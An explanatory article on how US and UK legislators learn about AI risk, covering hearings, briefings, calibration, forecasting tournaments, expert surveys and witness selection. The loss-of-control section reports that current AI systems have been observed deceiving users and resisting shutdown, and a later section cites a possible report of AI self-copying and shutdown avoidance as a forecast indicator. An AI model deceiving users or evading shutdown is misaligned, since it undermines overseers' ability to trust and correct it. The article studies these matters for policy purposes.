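# Informing legislators about AI risk: expert testimony, private briefings and whether policymakers end up calibrated

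## How legislators learn about AI risk, and what being calibrated would mean

Legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom learn about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through hearings and briefings. At a hearing, a legislative committee questions invited witnesses in public. At a briefing, someone privately explains an issue to a legislator or to a staffer, an employee who reads, drafts and advises on the legislator's behalf. In both settings, legislators and staffers have little time to form a view of a technology that changes within months, and sometimes of events that have no precedent. They can end up more confident than the evidence justifies, or less. A calibrated person's stated confidence matches outcomes, so about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen.

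### Hearings and briefings

Nobody testifies before a committee of Congress without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them, and the chair then usually sends a formal letter, according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, though a committee may decide to invite only witnesses who hold a particular one. Minority members of a House committee can demand at least one day of hearings for witnesses they choose, and nearly all Senate committees have a similar rule. In most House hearings, the majority invites the minority's witnesses after negotiation, and the formal right serves as a backstop, according to the Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025). Because the parties negotiate the balance of a panel, one with an alarmed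 witness and a sceptic may be fair to both parties without representing what researchers think.

The witness files a written statement in advance, at least a day ahead in the Senate and often 24 to 48 hours ahead in the House, and then summarises it aloud. The summary customarily lasts five minutes, but committees set their own limits. The House's "five-minute rule" instead limits how long each member may question each witness, as the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains. Staff often draft the members' questions. After the hearing, senators often send further questions in writing, and the Congressional Research Service notes in a companion guide to Senate testimony that committees may print the answers in the record. In five minutes, a witness can state a probability but explain little of the reasoning behind it. The reasoning has to go into the written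 statement or the later answers, where fewer members will see it.

Committees also use hearings for publicity. *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Sachs and Vincent, 1999) describes a committee as settling what information it needs and which points it wants to communicate before it decides to hold a hearing. Committees may also include a celebrity witness to attract cameras. A member's questions therefore do not reliably show what the member wanted to find out.

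In the British House of Commons the usual forum is the select committee, a group of MPs from several parties that examines one area of government. A committee normally opens an inquiry with a public call for written evidence, which anyone may answer, and often picks its witnesses from those who respond. According to House of Commons guidance (2022), witnesses should expect no slides, usually no opening statement, and up to two hours of questions. Committee staff give witnesses an informal idea of the questions beforehand. UK Parliament's *Witnesses and oral evidence* explains that staff also write a background paper for the members, sometimes with suggested questions. The inquiry usually ends in a report with recommendations, to which the government should respond within two months. A researcher without contacts therefore has a clearer way into a British inquiry than into a congressional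 one, although committees in both countries decide what they publish.

A private briefing has no comparable procedure. Transcripts are not routinely published, no opposing witness is present, and the person giving the briefing may come to request a specific action, such as signing a statement or sponsoring a bill. In Congress the listener is often a staffer, but in Britain it can well be the legislator. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that 126 of 140 introductory meetings in a campaign by the group ControlAI were with the parliamentarian in person. Privacy lets a legislator admit to knowing nothing about the subject, but it also means that a mistaken or one-sided claim may go uncorrected.

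### Staff and time

How much of this an office can absorb depends on its staff. Members of the House of Representatives had about 15 staff each on average in 2023, roughly eight in Washington and the rest in the district (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). The law caps each House member's permanent staff at 18. Senators had about 42 each in 2022, about 25 of them in Washington, based on totals from telephone directories (Petersen and Wolanin 2023, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*). These staff also answer constituents, handle the press and manage the schedule, so AI is usually one of several subjects that a single staffer covers.

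Committees have more specialised staff and do most of the detailed work on bills. In 2022 the Senate Commerce Committee had 71 staff and the Senate Judiciary Committee had 136. The House science committee had 44 in 2023. But House committees have lost more than a third of their staff since 1977, while members' offices have grown slightly.

A British MP has far less help. The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) funds MPs' offices. In *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*, the MP Nichols (2026), answering for the committee that oversees IPSA, said the core budget assumes five full-time staff, though many MPs employ more. IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* puts that budget at £276,540 for an MP outside London. García Martínez describes teams of two to five. Much of their work is helping constituents with individual problems, and IPSA reported in evidence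 published by UK Parliament that this casework had grown in volume and complexity since the 2024 election.

*State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) reports that 81% of senior congressional staff surveyed in late 2023 felt overwhelmed by the demands of their jobs. Only 138 of more than 2,700 invited staff replied, so the percentage deserves little weight. In an earlier survey by the same organisation, the Congressional Management Foundation, 6% of senior staff were very satisfied that members had adequate time and resources to understand and deliberate on policy, and 62% were dissatisfied to some degree, according to figures reproduced in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*. Access to expertise may be improving, since the share of staff very satisfied with Congress's in-house, nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023 (Goldschmidt, 2024).

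### What "AI risk" covers

Witnesses and briefers use the phrase "AI risk" for several different things, and the evidence for each is of a different sort.

Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as fraud, discriminatory decisions and sexualised deepfakes (fabricated images of real people). Researchers can count cases and interview victims. García Martínez credits deepfakes with leading some British parliamentarians to ask whether existing law is adequate. Misuse means deliberately using AI to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. The evidence comes partly from incidents and partly from tests of what a system would help a user do, but these tests do not show how many people would try.

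Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot regain control. Those who fear it most are thinking of superintelligence, AI that is better than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Some of them think it could lead to the death of all humans, a possibility called extinction risk. Observations of current systems deceiving users or resisting shutdown are relevant evidence, but concluding from them that a catastrophe could happen requires an argument about systems that do not yet exist.

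Job loss shows up in employment statistics, but it is hard to separate the effect of AI from everything else that moves the labour market. The worry about losing a race with China is that China might overtake the United States or its allies in AI, and that this would damage their security or prosperity. People often use this worry to argue against restrictions that the fear of losing control of AI would support.

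A legislator can be well calibrated about one of these and badly wrong about another. Recording that someone "takes AI risk seriously" provides almost nothing that a later event could confirm or refute. Checking a belief requires a stated event, a date and a probability.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Suppose a legislator's adviser gives each of ten factual statements about AI a 90% chance of being true, and six of them are true. For a calibrated adviser, about nine would be true, so this one is overconfident. Researchers have also found overconfidence in national security officials.

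The Brier score measures the error as the average squared difference between the probability given to each statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The six true statements each contribute (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and the four false ones each contribute (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 3.30, and the average over ten statements is 0.33.

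An adviser who said 60% every time would have scored 0.24, and one who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The confident adviser did worse than both, despite being right more often than not.

If a person gives the same probability p to every statement and a share s of them is true, the Brier score equals (p − s)² + s(1 − s). With six true out of ten, the second term is 0.24 whatever the person answers. The first term adds 0.09 if they answer 90%, 0.01 if they answer 50%, and nothing if they answer 60%.

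The remaining 0.24 comes from failing to tell true statements from false ones. A better-informed adviser might give 80% to five of the statements, four of which are true, and 40% to the other five, two of which are true. This adviser is just as well calibrated as the one who said 60% throughout, but scores 0.20. Calibration is therefore of limited value, because an adviser can achieve it by knowing only what share of the statements are true. A briefing that only taught legislators to express more doubt could improve their calibration without teaching them anything about AI.

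Ten statements is also a small sample. If the statements are independent, a person whose 90% judgements come true nine times in ten will still get six or fewer out of ten right about once in eighty tries. The example is strong evidence of overconfidence, but two or three misses would have been weak evidence.

Human extinction offers no series of repeated events against which to check forecasts. Suppose one expert puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% and another puts it at 20%. If people are still alive in 2100, the first expert gets a Brier score of 0.0001 and the second gets 0.04, where lower is better. Although these scores differ widely, survival favours the first expert by a factor of only about 1.24, because the first gave it a 99% chance and the second gave it 80%. If the catastrophe happens, nobody is left to score the forecasts. The lower forecast would therefore get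 the better score whenever scoring is possible, and that score would come decades too late to help a legislator deciding how to vote.

### Four substitutes

No one can run the direct test on such an event, so judgements about whether legislators are calibrated on AI have to rely on indirect tests.

The closest alternative to the direct test is to score forecasts on questions whose answers become known. A researcher can ask a legislator or an adviser how likely it is that an AI system will pass a named examination by June, or that a given bill will become law this year, and compute a Brier score when the date arrives. This measures calibration against real outcomes, but skill at forecasting the next twelve months may not extend to the questions that matter most, such as whether an unprecedented event will happen in thirty years. Errors on AI questions also tend to be correlated. A person who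 underestimates the pace of progress may miss a dozen questions for that one reason, so the twelve misses provide little more evidence than a single miss would. Few legislators state probabilities in public, so there is often nothing to score.

We can check a person's answers for consistency without waiting to see what happens. Someone who gives a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, but a 5% chance of human extinction from any cause by then, has made a mistake, because the second event includes the first. This test detects only contradictions, so a person who assigns zero to every catastrophe can pass it, as can one who is certain of catastrophe, if their answers are consistent. A person may also fail only because they read the two questions in a hurry.

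A third approach compares a legislator's answer with the spread of expert views. It can also test whether the legislator knows how wide that spread is, which is arguably more useful. If surveys show expert estimates ranging from near zero to well above 10%, a member who says "the experts agree" that extinction is likely, or that it is unlikely, has misjudged expert opinion. But experts have no track record on extinction either, and they may share a blind spot. The survey results also depend on whom the organizers count as experts and on who replies. When expert estimates vary widely, almost any answer falls within the range, so the comparison rules out very little.

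Finally, one can check whether legislators' beliefs move with evidence, using probability theory as the standard. Suppose a legislator thinks a claim is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then learn something three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds become 3 to 9, or 25%, so staying at 10% would be stubborn and jumping to 80% credulous. By the same standard, legislators should not be able to predict, before a briefing, which way it will move their beliefs on average. A legislator who expects every meeting about AI to leave them more alarmed should either be more alarmed already or suspect that the evidence is being selected.

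In practice, experts dispute ratios like the "three times as likely", so an observer can often judge which way a legislator's estimate should move but seldom how far. The observer also needs the legislator's estimate from before the briefing, which hardly anyone collects. Worse, politeness and salesmanship can shift an estimate in the same way as good evidence, and a legislator who reasons flawlessly from a briefing without knowing it is one-sided will still reach the wrong estimate.

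## What researchers can vouch for, and how to put it to a legislator

When a witness tells a committee how likely an AI catastrophe is, the number often comes from a forecasting tournament or a survey of specialists. The witness can vouch for who gave the number, when they gave it and how much others disagreed, but nobody can vouch for the probability of extinction itself. If the same forecasters also answered questions about the next few years, the witness can say how accurate those answers turned out to be.

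### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest exercise of this kind, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. In it, 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change (*What did forecasters get right and wrong*). Some were experts in one of these fields. The others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. The institute wanted to see whether people with opposing views could change each other's minds, and whether people who forecast the next few years well hold a particular view of the distant future.

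The participants worked in four stages, refining their forecasts in teams and writing down their reasons, and the organisers awarded prizes for good reasoning. Rewarding accuracy is harder when the outcome is decades away. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that good proxies for the outcome are hard to find. For forecasts about years after 2030, the organisers therefore used reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer.

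The two groups ended far apart on AI. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that by 2100 AI will drive humanity extinct or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median AI expert gave 3%, according to the table Rose Hadshar published with the institute. These medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 experts. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the median was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts.

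People who were better at predicting the other participants' answers tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the fifth of superforecasters who were best at this, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.088%. That would count in favour of the lower estimates if the same skill helps with forecasting the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so they may just have known their colleagues well.

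The experts were an unusual sample too. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people treat extinction risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Readers raised these figures in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and one suggested that experts willing to spend months on such a project may be more open than their colleagues to unusual ideas about the future.

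### Three benchmarks and one surprise

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). Participants had also forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

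| Result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Counting the benchmarks as three separate failures may overstate the evidence against the superforecasters. If the three results were independent, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 on the superforecasters' figures, or about 1 in 740. On the experts' figures it would be about 1 in 43, which is 17 times as likely. A legislator who began undecided about which group was the better guide to AI progress would then end up about 95% sure that it was the experts.

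But the results were not independent, because the same language models are scored on all three tests and a better model tends to do better on each. In the extreme case, the three results happen together or not at all, and the chance of all three is at most the chance of the least likely one. That is 7.2% for the superforecasters and 21.4% for the experts, a ratio of about 3. The undecided legislator should then be only about 75% sure that the experts are the better guide. The Olympiad result is slightly more independent, since it came later and required long proofs, but it also depended on progress in language models.

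Across all the resolved questions, the experts had no such lead, and the gap between the most and least accurate groups was small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual, so a witness has good reason to quote a group's median rather than a favourite expert.

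The participants were too optimistic about green hydrogen and about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts' median forecast was that such machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes in 2024, but they captured 0.01 million.

The institute then compared the participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found correlations close to zero. This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because with only 38 questions, several of them overlapping, much of the difference between two people's scores is luck, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero. For now, a witness cannot use the benchmark results to argue that the more worried experts are right about extinction, or the superforecasters' reputation to argue that those experts are wrong. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

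### Why discussion did not close the gap

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) consider this puzzling if participants were updating on evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if they were looking to confirm what they already believed on questions where no result would soon prove them wrong. In support of the second explanation, the paper reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

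The institute ran a smaller follow-up to find the reasons for the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes eight weeks of work in spring 2023 by eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven specialists worried about AI. Both groups estimated how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention after OpenAI released GPT-4.

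Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. Both thought powerful AI was very likely, with the sceptics giving a 90% chance and the worried group 88% that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to go far beyond human ability, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and whether society would respond adequately.

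These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group with the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The worried group was also readier to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. However, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group a 40% chance, that AI will severely harm humanity in some way within the next thousand years, so much of the disagreement is about timing.

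The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the best they found was a report by an independent evaluator that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would raise their estimates if such a report appeared, and the worried group would lower theirs if none did. But the participants expected this to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

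Rosenberg and colleagues give a numerical example of a useful sign. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and names an event that has a 20% chance of happening. If the event happens, the sceptic's estimate rises to 3.37%, and if not, it falls to 0.41%. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the chance of each, is still 1%, as it must be if the sceptic is consistent.

### Newer surveys

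The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a witness in late 2026 needs something more recent. In a large 2023 survey, researchers who had published at major AI venues gave a 50% chance that by 2047 AI systems could do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That was 13 years earlier than the 2022 estimate, according to PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the researchers were responding to real progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead.

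In a later survey, from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). There are seven of these famous problems, and a mathematical institute offered a million dollars for solving each one. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026, so the forecast already looks much too late.

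These surveys do not follow the same people over time, so they cannot show who changed their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to address this, and it puts questions to the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed forecasts from 339 experts. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. A witness who reports only the range of the experts' best guesses therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

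The panel forecast the mathematical milestone better than the survey of AI authors did, but its experts also tended to expect it too late. In August and September 2025, they gave AI a 10% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or helping substantially, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). One surprise on an event given a 10% chance does not prove that anyone was badly calibrated.

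Other forecasts have also been too low. Todd, who sits on the panel and was more optimistic than most of its members, predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had already solved 40% by the end of 2025, and reached 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. But AI has not yet had a large effect on employment or economic output, as forecasters predicted.

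Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and a different choice of forecasts might make the pattern look weaker. Todd also found that the leaders of AI companies had mostly been slightly too optimistic. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, also overestimated the pace of progress. Two of its authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

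In the panel's newer forecasts, from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Here AGI means AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If that agreement comes, the median expert expects it in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply about a 40% chance of that agreement by 2050, which a witness could easily misstate as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

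In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if it can by then match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Forecasters disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow that large, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

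| Source | Who answered, and when | Event by 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people | 0.38% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves under 5,000 people | 3% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% |
| Hadshar | AI experts, 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 12% |
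| Rosenberg and colleagues | Sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 0.12% |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Worried specialists, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent collapse | 20% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 10% |

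The tournament's AI experts gave a probability of 12% in 2022. Four years later, despite faster progress than they had expected, the panel's experts gave nearly the same event 10% at most. The choice of experts may have affected the answer more than four years of evidence did. The tournament drew many of its experts from effective altruism, whereas the panel includes economists, industry professionals and think-tank staff as well as computer scientists.

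Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people with training or experience in machine learning about the reasons for their views on AI risk. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a tool that people can control and switch off if it misbehaves. Others expected advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own.

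The first group knew less about research on AI safety. Of all the respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Field concludes that people who communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. That may be good advice, but the survey cannot show that explanations would change minds, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Also, only 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came through a single fellowship programme.

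About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that people generally overstate such risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, even though they sound opposed.

### Whether to ask for a probability of extinction

O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, criticise surveys that ask researchers for the probability of extinction. They argue that the question in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, treated researchers as though they had special knowledge of the future and left no room for other ways of thinking about harm. In their view, the answers shed "very little light" on how much researchers differ or how uncertain they are. They add that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

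In a survey in the summer of 2024, AI researchers were asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

Part of their criticism is well founded, because the form of a question can change the answers enormously. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public to estimate the chance of extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", the estimates were about a million times lower than when they asked in percentages. After a reader pointed this out below the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, an employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts had mostly thought about the subject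 before and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. That is a plausible guess, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter for an estimate like 3%.

However, the open question measures what worries researchers most, not how likely they think it is. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may still name fraud as the greatest worry, because fraud is already happening or because the researcher can do something about it. Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents in the survey of AI authors put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%, which is compatible with only 3.4% naming existential risk as their greatest worry.

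The 3.4% covers only the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues sorted under existential risk. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%). The five categories add up to 12%, more than malicious use. The real total may be lower, because one answer could go into as many as three categories. Many of these answers may also have had nothing to do with extinction. But a witness who says that "3% of researchers worry about losing control of AI" is misreporting the survey, because the 3.4% leaves out the answers sorted under alignment and control.

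O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than as a potential superintelligence. Yet 51% of their respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so these answers don't settle how researchers see AI either. The team collected its 4,260 usable responses more than two years ago, from about 100,000 invitations.

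Their complaint that probabilities hide uncertainty is fair when a witness quotes a single median, but it does not apply to the panel, where Murphy and colleagues could separate each expert's uncertainty from the disagreement between experts. A legislator deciding how much to spend on preventing a rare disaster also needs some idea of how likely it is, which a ranking of worries cannot provide. The ranking is useful for deciding what else a hearing should cover, because a committee that heard only about extinction would get a poor picture of what concerns most AI researchers.

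### Words and numbers

A witness who distrusts these numbers may instead call extinction from AI "very unlikely" or some lesser harm "very likely", but these words are vague. "Very unlikely" could describe both 3% and 0.38%, although the first is about eight times the second. One legislator may take "very likely" to mean 70% and another 95%, and nobody can later check how accurate the statement was.

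Words such as "high" and "low" are no better. One sceptic in the 2023 exercise wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another described the overall risk as "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". A witness could quote these sceptics as calling the risk either high or low.

National security experts often give vague estimates, and people have defended this on the grounds that precise numbers could bias analysts or decision makers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this through survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who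 estimated poorly.

The first result is a reason to give legislators numbers. It does not show which AI policy they would then favour, because they disagree about whether restricting AI or leaving it alone is the risky action. The second result suggests that asking legislators to write down their own estimates could make them more overconfident. Friedman and colleagues think that training may be able to correct this. Their subjects were not legislators, though, and a committee that hears about AI may react differently.

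A forecast can also mislead when it is reported without the question the forecasters were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict what share of their panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid. The average answer was 23%, which the institute reported in November 2025 as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. But someone might be nearly certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The institute corrected its report after critics objected, according to a comment below its *Introducing LEAP* (2025). Specialists in forecasting made this mistake in their own report, and a staffer condensing a briefing into two lines could easily make a similar one.

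### A paragraph of testimony

Suppose a witness wants to tell a committee about the estimates in the table above. This version takes a little over a minute to read aloud:

> Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Some specialists are well outside that range. In a 2023 study by the same institute, which asked about extinction or permanent collapse, a group of sceptics gave about 0.1% and a group of worried specialists gave 20%. One main reason for the disagreement is that experts differ on whether society would respond to the danger in time. Nobody has a track record of predicting such events. The sign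 to watch is the pace of progress. The panel's median is 10% if by 2030 AI can match the best humans at both mental and physical work, and 2% if it is still only an assistant to human workers.

The witness gives each probability in two forms because the form can affect how people see it. The 2023 figures show how far apart informed people can be, but they are not typical, because the organisers recruited people who disagreed strongly. If time is short, these figures can go into the written statement. The event, the date and the two medians have to stay together, since none of them means much alone.

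The pace of progress is a convenient sign because the experts said in advance what they would believe in each case. A witness could also use the sign from the 2023 study, which would be a report that AI systems can copy themselves and avoid shutdown. The participants chose that sign more than three years ago, so the witness would first have to check whether evaluators have already reported something similar.

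A misleading version can draw on the same research:

> Experts now say that a major AI disaster is more likely than not. Leading specialists put the risk to humanity's survival as high as 20%, and the forecasters who doubt this have already been proved wrong about AI.

The first sentence relies on another question from the 2026 survey, in which the median expert gave a 62% chance of an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. But a listener who then hears about humanity's survival will imagine something far worse. The 20% is the median answer from eleven people whom the organisers recruited because they were worried. The superforecasters did underestimate AI progress, but so did the experts, and accuracy on the tournament's short-term questions had no clear relation to views on long-term risk. The witness gives no dates or sources, so a staffer would have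 trouble checking any of these claims.

Reassuring testimony can mislead in the same way:

> Only 3% of AI researchers are worried about extinction, and the world's best forecasters put the risk below half of one percent.

The 3% are the researchers who named existential risk as their greatest worry in 2024, and others may have worried about it too. The forecasters gave their estimate in 2022, when they also gave an average probability of less than 10% to the results that AI later achieved on the three benchmarks and at the Mathematical Olympiad.

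## Who gets heard: witness lists, access and interests

Even if every witness reports the evidence accurately, the choice of witnesses can leave a committee with a distorted view. In Congress, that choice is mainly the committee chair's. Other members of the majority suggest names, but the chair has the final say, according to *How Are Politicians Informed?* by Ban, Park and You. The minority's right to a day with its own witnesses limits the chair's control only slightly. According to the Congressional Research Service, the chair still sets the date and decides whether those witnesses appear singly or as a panel, and the committee can rule testimony irrelevant.

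In September 2025 a House subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state laws on AI. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, names three Republican witnesses, two from think tanks and one from the University of Texas. All three argued for overriding the states. Legislators could learn from their arguments, but their agreement was no guide to what other experts thought, because a chair can choose witnesses for their views. If only one expert in five held this view, three experts drawn at random would all hold it less than 1% of the time, but a chair who wanted three such witnesses could find them every time.

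### What different witnesses supply

Ban, Park and You collected the names and affiliations of 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. Executive branch officials made up 25% of those with a known affiliation, and businesses, farm groups and trade associations about 17%. Universities and think tanks accounted for 8%. Committees now hear from about a fifth as many witnesses as in the late 1970s, so each invitation matters more.

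Three political scientists estimated how much analysis each kind of witness offers by counting words associated with reasoning and information in House transcripts. Officials and researchers used the highest proportion of these words, and private citizens and religious groups used the lowest. But the gap was small, since an official used 32 more of them than a citizen did in an average testimony of about 1,900 words. Word counts also don't measure whether the analysis was correct.

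Committees invite different witnesses depending on the stage of the legislation. When a hearing has no bill attached, they call relatively more researchers, officials and corporations. Once there is a bill, they call more labour unions, trade associations and membership groups, whose reactions help members judge whether it can pass. *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), the same authors' summary of their book, explains that members are more open to different views before they have a position to defend. A researcher who wants to inform a committee about AI therefore has a better chance before anyone has drafted a bill.

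When Congress loses its own experts, outside experts can also become a smaller share of its witnesses. In 1995 the Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised committees on science and technology since the 1970s. In the two House committees that had relied on it most, the share of witnesses from universities and think tanks then fell by at least 24%, relative to other committees. Ban and colleagues suggest that the office's staff had helped committees find suitable scientists and sort through their competing opinions. Because the affected group included only two committees, something else particular to them could have contributed to the fall.

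Researchers who are invited to testify may get few real questions. *Scientists in Congress*, a conference abstract by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstand (use their time to send political messages) more with research witnesses. They do so most with witnesses from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans grandstand more than Democrats and engage less with the analysis, especially when the witness comes from a university.

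### Six Senate hearings on AI

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines how this kind of selection affected the early debate on AI. It covers six hearings titled "Oversight of AI", which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, for a total of 15 hours. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, divided the testimony into passages of about three lines, grouped the passages by theme, and took notes on what the speakers assumed about AI.

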